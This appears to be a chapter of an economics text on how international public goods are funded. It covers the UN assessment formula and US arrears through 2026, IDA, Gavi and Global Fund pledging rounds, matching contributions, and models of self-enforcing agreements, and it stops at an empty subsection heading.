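Each member of the UN owes a fixed percentage of a budget that the members adopt together. It can't attach conditions to these dues, as it can to a gift, or choose which part of the UN's work they support. But many governments pay late, in part or not at all. In 2026 the largest payer owed more than $4 billion, and the UN came within weeks of running out of cash.

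### From national income to a percentage

The UN General Assembly sets each member's percentage of UN expenses for three years at a time. A technical body, the Committee on Contributions, calculates the percentages. The Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) contains the rules and rates for 2025 to 2027.

The committee starts with gross national income, the total that a country's residents earn, converted into dollars at market exchange rates. To limit the effect of a single bad year, it averages income over three years and over six, then takes the mean of the two results. The data end in 2022, so the 2027 rates are based on incomes at least five years old.

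The committee then subtracts part of the foreign debt of countries below the high-income level. The rule treats the debt as repaid over eight years, so the committee deducts an eighth of it from each year's income.

Countries with below-average income per head get a larger reduction. If y is a country's income per head and ȳ is the world average, its rate falls by

0.8 × (1 − y/ȳ).

A country with half the average income per head therefore gets 40% off. Countries above the average share the cost of these reductions.

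The formula applies its limits last. Every state owes at least 0.001% of the budget ($34,504 in 2026), and 28 states pay this minimum. The least developed countries, a UN list of the poorest states, owe at most 0.01% each, so Bangladesh, with about 170 million people, owes $345,043. No state owes more than 22%, a cap that affects only the United States, and other members make up the difference.

The table takes India and the United States through these steps. The shares of world income are rounded.

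| Step | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world income | 3.2% | 25% |
| After the debt deduction | 3.1% | no deduction |
| After the low-income reduction | 1.1% | more than 25%, because it helps pay for others' reductions |
| After the limits | 1.106% | 22% |
| Regular dues for 2026 | $38 million | $759 million |

India's income per head is about 18% of the world average, so its reduction is about 66%. Its dues come to less than three cents per person a year, compared with about $2.20 in the United States. Countries such as Germany pay for much of the reductions. Germany has roughly 4.5% of world income but owes 5.692% of the budget.

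### The surcharge for peacekeeping

Peacekeeping has a separate budget and its own scale, which adjusts the regular rates. The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) sorts members into levels, mostly by income per head. Rich countries such as Germany and Japan pay their regular rate. Singapore and Qatar get a discount of 7.5%, India and Brazil 80%, and the least developed countries 90%.

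The five permanent members of the Security Council pay for the discounts through a surcharge. The usual justification is that they can veto any mission and so have a special responsibility for those they approve. In 2026 the surcharge adds 18.8% to each member's rate, raising the American rate from 22% to 26.1371% and the Chinese rate from 20.004% to 23.7657%. Together the five owe 61.7% of the peacekeeping budget, compared with 51.9% of the regular budget.

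Bargaining also affects the scale. When the Assembly adopted the current rates, the Bahamas, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia obtained a 7.5% discount for these three years only, and the permanent members again make up the difference.

India's rate falls to 0.2212%, so it owed about $12 million towards the 2025–26 peacekeeping budget, while the United States owed $1.41 billion.

### Capacity to pay and benefit

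The Assembly reaffirms each time it adopts a scale that members should pay broadly according to their capacity. A Lindahl share depends on what a state gains. The two rules give the same shares if all countries have the payoff of Example A with the same weight on the public good. Each country's Lindahl payment is then the same fraction of its income, so charging in proportion to income also charges in proportion to benefit.

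The faster the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer, the more the Lindahl scheme favours poor countries. Papanastasiou and colleagues estimated for NATO that a 1% rise in income lowers this value by about 1.6%. If people everywhere benefit equally from the UN's work, someone with 18% of the average income would then be willing to pay a share of their income about 36% as large as the average person's. The UN formula leaves India with about 34% of the rate that its income alone would imply, so the low-income reduction is close to what a benefit principle would produce.

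By the same estimate, Americans, whose income is about six times the world average, would pay almost three times as large a share of their income as the average person. On this measure, the 22% maximum is far too low. But the calculation assumes that Americans value the UN's work as much as others do, and recent US governments have clearly valued it less.

The two principles diverge further for peacekeeping. Peace in South Sudan matters most to its neighbours, but Uganda, one of them, owes only 0.001% of the cost. The surcharge on permanent members roughly charges them for benefit, since they decide where missions go, but it does not track influence closely. Russia has a veto and owes 2.5%, while Japan has none and owes 6.9%.

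Dues based on income also leave states disagreeing about the size of the budget. Suppose two countries each have an income of 10, but the first puts a weight of ½ on the public good and the second ¼. If they split the cost equally, the first wants a total of 10 and the second wants 5. If they pay Lindahl shares of two-thirds and one-third, both want 7.5. Under equal dues, the second country would pay 3.75 towards that total instead of 2.5, and would have reason to object even if it did not want to free ride.

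The advantage of basing UN dues on national income is that income is fairly easy to check, and a government can't lower its dues by claiming to care little about peace.

### Article 19

The main penalty for not paying is the loss of a state's General Assembly vote, which Article 19 of the UN Charter imposes once arrears reach two years' dues. The Assembly can let a state keep its vote if the failure to pay was beyond its control, and the Committee on Contributions reviews such requests every year. Schaefer (2026) reports in testimony to a US House committee, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, that in 2025 the Assembly granted waivers to Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe but not to Afghanistan, Ecuador or Venezuela.

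The penalty is the same for every state, but the sums at stake are not. Suppose a state owes d, values each dollar that the UN spends at b dollars, and puts a value of P on avoiding the penalty. If nobody replaces the money it withholds, it gains by paying only when

P ≥ (1 − b)d.

Article 19, which takes away a state's General Assembly vote, is weakest against the states that owe the most. A state on the minimum rates owes about $40,000 a year for both budgets, so almost any value it puts on its vote is enough to make paying worthwhile. The United States owes about $2.2 billion for 2026. If it valued each dollar of UN spending at 25 cents, it would have to value its General Assembly vote at $1.65 billion a year to have reason to pay. Article 19 doesn't affect its vote or veto in the Security Council, which matter far more to it.

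Human Rights Watch points out that a state can keep its vote by making small partial payments, but this works only until its arrears approach the limit of two years' dues. After that, the state must pay about a full year's dues every year to stay below the limit. Article 19 in effect gives each member a permanent, interest-free loan of almost two years' dues.

The United States has nearly used up this loan. It owed $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, and the approved budgets and US assessment rates imply that two years of its dues are roughly $4.4 billion. In August Eugene Chen, a former UN official, said that the United States would likely lose its vote in January 2027 unless it paid more than the large payment then under way (The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*).

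The Assembly has avoided enforcing the rule against a great power before. The Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo, and by 1964 its arrears had reached the two-year limit. To avoid taking away its vote, the Assembly went through almost its whole session without voting. The United States had wanted to apply Article 19 but gave up in 1965, reserving the right to make similar exceptions for itself.

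### Who pays, and when

Members must pay their regular budget dues within 30 days of the bill, which in 2026 meant by 8 February. According to the United Nations (2026), 55 of the 193 members had paid in full by then. Nine of them, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, paid on 9 January, the first payment date listed. By 1 October, 143 had paid in full.

At the end of 2025, 151 states had paid that year's regular dues in full. Since 2001 the year-end figure has ranged from 117 in 2002 to 153 in 2021, so at least 40 governments have ended each year without paying in full. Of the 50 that had not paid in full by 1 October 2026, 42 owe less than 0.1% of the budget each. These states save very little by not paying, so free riding is a poor explanation for most of them. War, a shortage of dollars or a disorganised finance ministry is more likely.

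China pays its UN dues in full but late. It completed its payment for 2024 on 27 December, for 2025 on 29 October and for 2026 on 1 September. The UN charges no interest, so a state gains by waiting. China's bill for 2026 was $641 million, and at an interest rate of 4%, holding that sum from the due date until September would have been worth about $14 million.

A state that owes a fifth of the UN's budget does more damage by paying late than dozens of small states do by defaulting. The UN needs cash every month for salaries, and it can't borrow on the markets as a government can.

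### How the American arrears grew

The United States has long paid late too. The Congressional Research Service traces part of the delay to the 1980s, when President Reagan withheld money from the UN and the State Department began paying some dues a year late, a practice that continues.

The debt also grew because Congress capped the American contribution at 25% of peacekeeping costs in 1994, although the UN was charging more. Congress often waived the cap until 2017. By the time the United States stopped paying its UN dues in 2025, the cap alone had created more than $1 billion of arrears. At current rates it leaves about $61 million a year unpaid, so it accounts for little of the recent increase in the debt.

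Most of that increase comes from President Trump's government holding back payments while it reviewed US membership of international organisations. For the 2026 fiscal year it asked Congress for no money for UN peacekeeping dues, citing failed missions and "disproportionately high" American rates. In July 2025 Congress also cancelled $361 million it had approved for peacekeeping and $202 million for dues to international organisations. The government did pay about $680 million for peacekeeping that October.

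The table shows unpaid dues in billions of dollars.

| Date | Regular budget, all members | Regular budget, United States | Peacekeeping, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1 October 2025 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 30 April 2026 | 2.80 | 2.04 | 2.25 |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 2.95 |

Unpaid dues to the regular budget are highest early in the year, when bills have gone out and many states have yet to pay. In April the United States owed 73% of the total. By the autumn China had paid, and the United States owed about nine-tenths of what remained. The US government disputes some of the debt and says it owes much less.

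The United States paid about $160 million in February 2026, which Reuters (2026) put at less than 5% of what it owed. In September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). These payments total about $987 million, or about 45% of the year's dues.

In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned member states that the UN risked financial collapse. In a letter that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn obtained, he wrote that the situation was "categorically different" from earlier shortfalls because governments had formally announced that they would not pay.

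### Refunding money that never arrived

A 75-year-old accounting rule made these arrears more damaging. If the UN did not spend its whole budget, it had to credit the difference against members' later dues, including those of members in arrears. It had to do this even when it had underspent only because members had not paid.

Suppose the budget is $100 million every year and one state, which owes 20%, never pays. In the first year the UN receives and spends $80 million. Under the old rule it must credit members with the $20 million it did not spend, so it bills only $80 million in the second year. The states that pay owe $64 million of that, so the UN spends $64 million and credits members with the unspent $36 million the year after.

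| Year | Spending under the old rule, $ million | Spending without the refund, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 64 | 80 |
| 3 | 51 | 80 |

The UN's actual decline is slower, because credits take longer to arrive and the organisation has some reserves. But the example shows how one state's default could keep shrinking the budget even if all the others paid in full.

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended this rule for a four-year trial. The UN will now return unspent money only if it received that money. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN controller and chief budget official, said that under the old rule the UN would have had to give up $225 million of peacekeeping money in July 2026, $420 million of the regular budget in January 2027 and another $900 million of peacekeeping money in July 2027. He added that the change "does not do away with all the problems" (Xinhua's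 *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)).

Under the change, states that pay lose credits they would otherwise have received, but they do not have to cover the missing American dues. As at the WHO, when the largest payer stops paying, no other member's bill rises and the organisation cuts its work instead.

### Cuts and the position at the end of 2026

The Assembly cut the regular budget by $270 million for 2026 and abolished about 2,900 posts. The peacekeeping budget fell from $5.4 billion to $5.1 billion in July. Guterres had already told missions in October 2025 to spend 15% less and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. By October 2026 the UN had just over 44,000 peacekeeping personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service, down from more than 60,000 in late 2025.

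Human Rights Watch reports that the UN human rights office carried out 5,000 monitoring missions in 2025, down from 11,000 in 2024, though falling voluntary gifts also contributed to the drop. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council ordered an inquiry into abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the inquiry hired its first staff only in June 2026.

A smaller budget doesn't help if states pay too late. In July, Ramanathan expected the cash for the regular budget to run out by the end of August. China's payment on 1 September and the US payment later that month together equalled about 40% of the annual budget and kept the UN running, but it still has almost no reserves.

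In October Guterres proposed a 2027 budget 1.2% below this year's and warned that savings alone would not end the cash crisis (Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026)). The Assembly did not finish negotiating the last budget until 30 December. A new Secretary-General takes office in January, when the United States could lose its vote.

On 18 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, complained that the American debt was affecting the UN's work (Sputnik's *US Debt to UN Affects Organization's Activity* (2026)). Russia paid its own dues in March this year, but in early December 2025 it still owed money for 2025.

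### Free riding or pressure?

Many members see the American arrears as free riding. In May 2026 the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, complained that one state owed most of the money "despite having the capacity to pay". The formula supports the complaint, because it charges the United States a smaller share of the regular budget than its share of world income, and a share of the peacekeeping budget about equal to its share of world income. The United States also continues to use the Security Council, whose costs others now cover.

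Free riders want others to fill the gap when they don't pay, but under the UN's scale nobody does. A government that valued the UN's work but withheld its dues would therefore see that work shrink. The American government has pressed for the cuts, which fits a low valuation of the UN, or an attempt to bargain, better than it fits free riding in the strict sense.

Schaefer, of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends withholding as a bargaining tool. He argues that other members are indifferent to waste and that the UN resists reform unless it risks losing money. The scale gives this argument some support. The 129 members with the lowest rates together owe 1.7% of the regular budget, yet they are enough for a two-thirds majority in the Assembly. A state on the minimum rate pays $10 for every million dollars of extra spending, so it has little reason to oppose spending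 that helps it even slightly.

Large payers have some protection against such a majority, because the Assembly nearly always adopts budgets by consensus. They can object before a budget passes, which makes refusing to pay afterwards harder to justify. The United States could also argue that it was not free riding across the UN system as a whole. In 2024 it gave $11 billion in voluntary contributions on top of $3.2 billion in dues, whereas China gave $265 million on top of $2.2 billion. That argument weakened in 2025, when the United States cut most of its voluntary funding as well.

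Withholding can work as pressure only if the other side knows what would end it. Schaefer says his own government's review was late and often unexplained, and he urges it to publish its conditions and pay when the UN meets them. Only $153 million of the American arrears is what Washington calls "policy-based withholdings", tied to bodies it opposes, such as the Human Rights Council. The rest reduces funding for the whole organisation, including the parts that the United States supports.

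### What withholding has won

Withholding has changed UN rules before. In 1985 Congress voted to cut American dues to 20% of the budget unless large payers got more say over it. The next year the Assembly agreed to seek consensus on budgets, which gave the United States something close to a veto over the total.

Withholding later won the United States a lower rate as well. In the late 1990s it again owed large sums and was close to losing its vote. Congress tied payment of the arrears to reforms in a law known as the Helms-Biden agreement. In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum rate from 25% to 22%, where it remains, and the UN recovered much of the debt. At the 2026 budget, those three percentage points are worth about $104 million a year, which other members pay.

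For 2025 and 2026, Schaefer credits American pressure with the $270 million budget cut, the loss of 2,900 posts, smaller peacekeeping missions and closer oversight of building projects. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the cash shortage, which would have forced the UN to cut spending whatever Washington demanded. The direct saving to the United States is also small, since its 22% share of the $270 million is $59 million a year.

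There is less evidence of deeper reform. In January 2026 the State Department's inspector general found that the office responsible for UN policy had struggled to measure progress on management reform (Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026)). Congress had also required written agreements giving American auditors access to the financial records of organisations it funds, but in June the department reported that no UN body had signed one.

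A state that withholds its dues can also lose influence. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency that sets labour standards, cancelled the appointment of a senior American official as its deputy head because American payments were late. Human Rights Watch recommends that other UN bodies do the same. This penalty takes away a benefit that only the defaulting state enjoys. Unlike Article 19, it can hurt a large state more than a small one, because Americans hold many of the UN's senior posts.

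## Pledging rounds and matching gifts

Dues follow a formula that binds every member, while each government decides on ordinary gifts alone. A replenishment falls between the two, because governments choose what to pay but do so in the same months and know what the others are offering. A match links payments more closely, because one government promises to add to whatever another gives.

### How IDA raises its money

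The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) serves 78 of the poorest countries, and its donors negotiate a new round every three years. *Additions to IDA Resources* (World Bank, 2025) sets out the terms of the twenty-first round, IDA21, which runs from July 2025 to June 2028. The target for donors' contributions was $26.5 billion. IDA planned to combine these with loan repayments and market borrowing to commit up to $100 billion.

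Each donor's burden share is the percentage of the target that it covers, and these shares no longer add up to 100%. Before IDA21 the gap was 31.53%, so if every donor had paid its usual share of $26.5 billion, the round would have raised only about $18 billion. The World Bank therefore calculated shares from an inflated target of $38.7 billion, so that the donors' usual 68% would come to $26.5 billion. Norway's pledge of $468 million is 1.21% of the inflated target but 1.97% of what donors actually promised.

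The promises came to at most $23.7 billion, and the gap widened to 38.29%. If the next round keeps the same target and method, the inflated figure will rise to about $42.9 billion, and a donor that keeps its share will pay 11% more. Donors that keep their shares therefore replace part of what others withdraw, but no rule requires them to keep those shares.

After the talks, each government deposits a formal commitment. A government whose parliament has not yet approved the money can deposit a qualified commitment, which obliges it only to do its best to get approval. Donors pay in three equal yearly instalments, in cash or in promissory notes that IDA normally cashes over nine years.

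IDA gives donors one vote for every $17,670 they pay and withholds votes in proportion to any shortfall. This private return is small for a large donor, since a $3.2 billion contribution buys about 181,000 votes, less than half a percent of the total.

### Why promising together can raise more

Suppose the two countries in Example A, each with an income of 10, meet to pledge. If both promise 5 without conditions, each still gains by giving less. If instead each promises 5 only if the other gives 5 too, and both return to their Nash gifts of 3.33 if either refuses, a country that refuses gets a payoff of 1.90 instead of 1.96. Each therefore does better to keep its promise.

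Pledging one after another, without conditions, can lead to a worse outcome than deciding separately. If one country in Example A commits first, it does best to give nothing and let the other pay 5, just as if it had left the group. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria took some of this risk in its latest round, when it collected pledges at several events instead of a single summit. Its *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) reports that this brought in early pledges, but warns that donors may delay decisions unless the round has a clear end.

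With many donors, a condition changes behaviour only if a single refusal can trigger it. IDA21 took effect once IDA had received commitments worth 60% of the expected total. Until then, IDA could use only a third of what early donors had committed. No single donor was large enough to block the round. The three largest original pledges, from the United States, Japan and Britain, made up about 39% of the total, so the round would have gone ahead even if all three had stayed out.

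A 100% threshold would make every donor's commitment decisive, but then one parliament's refusal could leave 78 countries without money. The 60% rule avoids this danger and ensures that most of the money is in place on time, but it gives donors little protection against one another's cuts.

### What became of the IDA21 pledges

Donors made their IDA21 pledges in Seoul in December 2024. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IDA21 replenishment limps to conclusion with amid wider aid cuts* (2024), Norway raised its contribution by 50%, Korea by 45% and the United States by 15%, to $4 billion. African leaders had asked for a package of at least $120 billion.

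In May 2025 the Trump administration cut the American pledge to $3.2 billion. The $23.7 billion total appears to include the original pledge, so donors will probably provide about $22.9 billion. Britain put its $2.5 billion pledge under review but now says it is honouring it. The Center for Global Development found that the other donors had largely reaffirmed theirs. The American cut did not set off other withdrawals, but no other donor made up the difference, and the Center thought IDA could cover it by borrowing more.

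The United States has not secured even the smaller sum. The U.S. Code's *Twenty-first replenishment* authorises a contribution of $3,198,552,000, but Congress must still appropriate the money, normally in three yearly instalments. For the 2026 budget, the U.S. Treasury requested $1.07 billion for IDA in *Treasury International Programs*. The Bank Information Center's *Civil society calls for Congress to meet U.S. commitments* reports that a House committee approved a bill with no money for IDA.

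The United States needs $1.067 billion for 2027 to stay on schedule, but the administration has asked for $887 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank* (2026) says the $887 million would be the lowest American contribution in more than 20 years. The Bank Information Center's *How will appropriators support U.S. commitments to the MDBs in FY27?* reports that the House committee approved only about $500 million. The administration also asked Congress to cancel $197 million that it had already approved for the African Development Fund.

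Donors' contributions to IDA have barely changed in recent rounds. They gave $23.5 billion to IDA19, according to Devex's *World Bank hits IDA replenishment target despite smaller US pledge*, and the same amount to IDA20, according to the World Bank's *Contributor Countries*. The total package grew from $82 billion in IDA19 to $93 billion in IDA20 and $100 billion in IDA21. The Center for Global Development's *A Big IDA22 Risks Shortchanging Future Replenishments* attributes most of the growth since IDA17 to borrowing and warns that high interest rates could make later rounds much smaller.

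Britain cut its contribution to IDA20 by 55%, or about $1.8 billion, while the United States and France gave more, according to Devex's *Donors fail to hit expectation for IDA20 despite record $93B haul*. The total stayed the same, which is consistent with the pure Nash model's prediction that other donors will make up for one donor's cut. However, the other donors may have planned their increases before they knew of the British cut, and inflation reduced what the total could buy.

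Talks on the World Bank's next funding round for the poorest nations have just opened in Tashkent. Strohecker (2026), in *World Bank aims to match record $100 billion funding round for poorest nations*, reports that the Bank again wants $100 billion, although donors are under pressure to spend more on defence.

### Gavi and the Global Fund

Two large health funds also held pledging rounds in 2025. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, planned a budget of $11.9 billion for 2026–30 and had secured a little over $9 billion when its Brussels summit ended in June. The previous American administration had promised about $1.6 billion, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the summit that the United States would give no more money until Gavi did more about vaccine safety. Britain pledged £1.25 billion, down from £1.65 billion in the previous round.

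The Global Fund sought $18 billion in its eighth replenishment and had pledges of $12.65 billion by the end of March 2026.

| Round | Target, $ billion | Secured, $ billion | American pledge, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA21 | 26.5 | about 22.9 | 4.0, cut to 3.2 |
| Gavi, 2026–30 | 11.9 | over 9 | 1.6, withdrawn |
| Global Fund, eighth round | 18.0 | 12.65 | 4.6, after 6.0 in the seventh |

The Global Fund raised $11.4 billion, including $4.6 billion from the United States (Health Policy Watch, *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States*, 2025). France, traditionally the second-largest donor, cut its contribution by 58% from €1.6 billion and blamed its budget deficit (Health Policy Watch, *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*). Of the seven early donors covered in Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact*, Germany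 and Britain gave less than before, Denmark and Spain gave more, and Switzerland, Australia and Norway held steady.

These results don't show what governments would have given without the rounds. The Global Fund points out that its total fell by 14% from an adjusted figure for the seventh round, while rich donors' total aid fell by 23% in 2025. But this compares a three-year pledge with a single year's spending, and the donors may have favoured the Global Fund even without a pledging round.

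Pledges are also easier to make than to pay. By March 2026 the Global Fund had received 86% of the adjusted pledges from its seventh round, compared with 92% for the sixth and 95% for the fifth at the same stage. A government that pledges at a summit gets the credit at once but may leave the payments to its successor.

### Matching

A match lowers the price of giving. If another country adds a dollar to each dollar Kenya gives, an extra dollar for the public good costs Kenya 50 cents.

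Joel Guttman modelled this in 1978, in *Understanding Collective Action*. Each country first announces a match rate, and then all of them choose their basic gifts. Suppose both countries in Example A match at the rate m. A dollar of basic gift now adds 1 + m dollars to the total, so each country gives until G = (1 + m)c. Together they consume 20 − G, which gives

G = 20(1 + m) / (3 + m).

Two countries contribute a total of 6.67 without matching, 8.57 when each adds 50 cents per dollar of the other's basic gift, and the optimum of 10 when they match dollar for dollar. At the optimum, each country makes a basic gift of 2.5 and adds 2.5 to match its partner's. With ten such countries, all matching one another's basic gifts dollar for dollar, the price to each country of adding a dollar to the total falls to 10 cents, and the total rises from 9.09 to the optimum of 50.

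The countries also have to choose the right rate. In *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (2007), Boadway, Song and Tremblay study how the result depends on which countries can commit themselves. If only one country in Example A can commit itself, it does best by offering 50 cents for each dollar its partner gives. The partner then gives 5 and the matching country adds 2.5, for a total of 7.5. The matching country gains, but its partner's payoff falls from 1.90 with no match to 1.81.

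When both countries can commit, neither gains by offering less than a full match. If one lowers its rate to 50 cents on the dollar while the other still matches dollar for dollar, giving is cheaper for the first country than for the second. The first gives 5, the second matches it, and the total is still 10.

Countries with unequal incomes need different matching rates. If their incomes are 8 and 12, dollar-for-dollar matching makes each country pay half of a total that the richer one chooses. It chooses 12, so the poorer country pays 6 and has only 2 left to consume. To reach the optimum of 10, the richer country has to add $1.50 to each dollar the poorer one gives, and the poorer country has to add 67 cents to each dollar the richer one gives. The richer country then pays 6 and the poorer one 4. These are the Lindahl payments, and the poorer country has reason to refuse them.

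A promise to match works only if other countries believe it. In Example A, a country whose partner gives nothing would like to give 5, but a match requires it to give nothing. If its partner has already given 5, it would rather add 2.5 than the 5 it promised. A government therefore needs some way to bind itself, such as a law or money paid in advance to a third party.

Donors can also undo a match. If a government matches gifts to a vaccine fund but takes each matching dollar out of its own vaccine programme, its partner's dollar adds one dollar to total vaccine spending instead of two. The real price of giving is then a dollar again. If both countries do this, total giving returns to 6.67.

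### The American limit on the Global Fund

American law contains something close to a match. In 2003 Congress set up the country's main programme against AIDS abroad, and the same act caps American contributions at 33% of all the money the Global Fund receives. The United States can therefore give about $1 for every $2 that others give.

The limit doesn't oblige the United States to give anything, and it acts as a match only when the United States has promised more than the limit allows. Another dollar from Germany then releases about 50 cents of American money, so each extra dollar the Global Fund receives costs Germany about 67 cents. The limit is more credible than a promise made at a summit because it has the force of law.

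In the Global Fund's eighth round, the United States pledged $4.6 billion, with one dollar to be released for every two pledged by other donors. The full amount therefore required about $9.2 billion from them. After the summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, they were still $2.46 billion short, according to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*. By the end of March 2026 their pledges had reached about $8.05 billion, enough to release roughly $4 billion of the American pledge. The remaining $600 million or so depended on about $1.15 billion more.

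There is little evidence that the limit raised other countries' gifts. In the seventh round the United States promised $6 billion, which required about $12 billion from others, but they pledged a little under $10 billion. Their pledges fell by roughly a sixth in the eighth round, although the American offer still stood. France cut its pledge by about €930 million, even though under the limit this could cost the Global Fund about another €460 million in American money.

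This evidence does not prove that the limit had no effect. Other governments might have cut even more without it, and researchers have no similar donors to compare them with because the limit has applied to every donor since 2003. But the limit clearly makes losses worse. When other donors withdraw a dollar, the pure Nash model predicts that the United States would replace part of it. Once the limit binds, the United States must instead cut its own contribution by about 50 cents, so the Global Fund loses about $1.50.

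### When joint funding raises the price

Some public goods depend on a country that wants payment for supplying them, such as one whose forest shelters rare species. Bayer and Urpelainen (2012) argue in *Funding Global Public Goods* that such a country can extract more from donors that pay together.

In one model, the recipient names a price and two donors respond. Suppose the project costs the recipient 3 and is worth 6 to Germany and 4 to Canada. If the donors fund projects separately, the recipient asks for 6, Germany pays, and Canada benefits without paying. If the donors can split the price, the recipient asks for 10, and both contribute because neither would fund the project alone at that price.

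| | Price | Recipient's gain | Germany's gain | Canada's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate funding | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint funding | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The project goes ahead in both cases. Joint funding only shifts Canada's gain to the recipient, so Canada has a reason to oppose a joint fund even though it values the project.

The high price is risky for the recipient, because domestic politics may stop a donor from paying. Suppose each donor has a 20% chance of being blocked. Asking for 10 then brings in 6.4 on average, and asking for 6 brings in 4.8, so the recipient asks for 10 even though the project fails 36% of the time. If the chance of being blocked is 60%, the safest price, 4, brings in the most. Bayer and Urpelainen conclude that recipients demand most when donors value the good about equally and are likely to be able to pay. Their comparison leaves out the recipient's own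 cost, which makes the recipient seem too cautious. If we subtract the cost of 3 whenever the project goes ahead, the recipient would ask for 6 instead of 4 when the chance of being blocked is 60%.

Milner (2006), in *Why multilateralism?*, sets out the opposite argument. A recipient can play separate donors off against one another, so a multilateral agency may work as a cartel that gets the donors more influence for less money. She notes that the evidence for this view is not strong and that donors still give most aid directly.

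The disagreement depends largely on who proposes the payment. If Germany and Canada jointly made a final offer, they could pay little more than 3 and keep nearly all of the gain of 7. Bayer and Urpelainen let the recipient move first because its government knows best which projects are feasible. They report that their result still holds if donors can credibly refuse very aggressive demands. They also suggest comparing recipients' demands on joint funds with those on single donors, but they don't carry out that test.

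Their remedy is a firm ceiling on what a joint fund will pay. A replenishment already has one because donors fix the total before any country applies. IDA then divides most of its money by a formula based on countries' needs and policies, so a recipient has little chance to hold out for a higher price. The objection applies better to single projects that only one country can supply.

Bayer and Urpelainen's examples include the fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and Ecuador's plan for Yasuní national park. Ecuador proposed to leave the fifth of its oil that lay under the park in the ground in return for $3.6 billion from foreign donors, and in 2010 it set up a trust fund with the UN to collect the money. Donors paid in only about $13 million, and Ecuador abandoned the plan in 2013.

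## When cooperation holds without an enforcer

No court could make foreign donors pay Ecuador, and none can hold a state to a treaty it wants to leave. An agreement between states therefore lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside, which economists call self-enforcement. In the standard model, very few states stay in. Yet some real agreements have kept nearly every state as a member for decades, either because they changed what a state gains by joining or because the good was easier to supply than the model assumes.

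### Why large agreements fall apart

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, studied which pollution treaties would survive if any state could leave. Their reasoning also applies to other public goods. Example C has ten identical states. Each receives a monetary benefit equal to the total supply, Q, and pays q²/2 for its own contribution, q.

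A state that decides alone gives 1 unit, because another unit would cost it more than it gains. The ten states together supply 10 units, and each has a payoff of 9.5. If they maximise their joint payoff, each considers a unit's value to the whole group and gives 10 units, which raises the total to 100 and each state's payoff to 50.

If only k states sign an agreement, each member gives k because it counts the benefit to all k members, and each outsider still gives 1.

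| Members | Total supplied | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | A member's payoff if it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | none outside | 81.5 |

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A state that leaves a group of k members cuts its own gift from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. The total falls by 2(k − 1), half of it from the leaver's own cut and half because each remaining member has one partner fewer to count and gives one unit less. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

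2(k − 1) ≥ (k² − 1)/2,

which holds only up to k = 3. With three members each is exactly indifferent, and a fourth state would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out. The largest stable agreement therefore supplies 16, against 10 with no agreement and 100 at the joint optimum.

The test doesn't depend on the number of states, so a hundred such states would also stop at three members and supply 106 units out of a possible 10,000. Barrett finds more generally that an agreement can attract many members only when cooperation would add little. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise find that stable coalitions tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

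Other economists think an agreement among all states can last. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, compares the two schools. Much of their disagreement is about what the others would do after one state leaves. In Example C, the leaver gets 81.5 if the other nine keep cooperating and 9.5 if they all stop. The nine would earn 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate, so their threat to disband is hard to believe. But a group of nine isn't stable either. If it shrank step by step to three, the first state to leave would get 15.5, far less than the 50 it gave up. A government that looked that far ahead would stay.

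### Repeated dealings

States deal with one another year after year, so they can punish cheating later. Suppose all ten states in Example C give 10 in every round, and if any state cheats, they all go back to giving 1 forever. A state that cheats gets 90.5 in that round, 40.5 more than it would by cooperating, but gets 40.5 less in every later round. A state therefore gains nothing overall by cheating if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one, which almost any government does.

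The threat is weak because the punishment hurts everyone. After one state cheats, the other nine would each get 9.5 by carrying out the threat and 50 by forgiving, so the threat doesn't deter a state that expects forgiveness. Barrett's second model allows only punishments that the injured states would not want to renegotiate. His conclusion is nearly as pessimistic as for a single round.

Cooperation also depends on how quickly states notice cheating. If the others need two rounds to notice, cooperation holds only among states that value the next round at least 71% as much as the present one. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, therefore model international institutions as an investment that makes the game run faster. An organisation that publishes who has complied shortens the time in which a state can gain by cheating.

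### Making it costly to stay out

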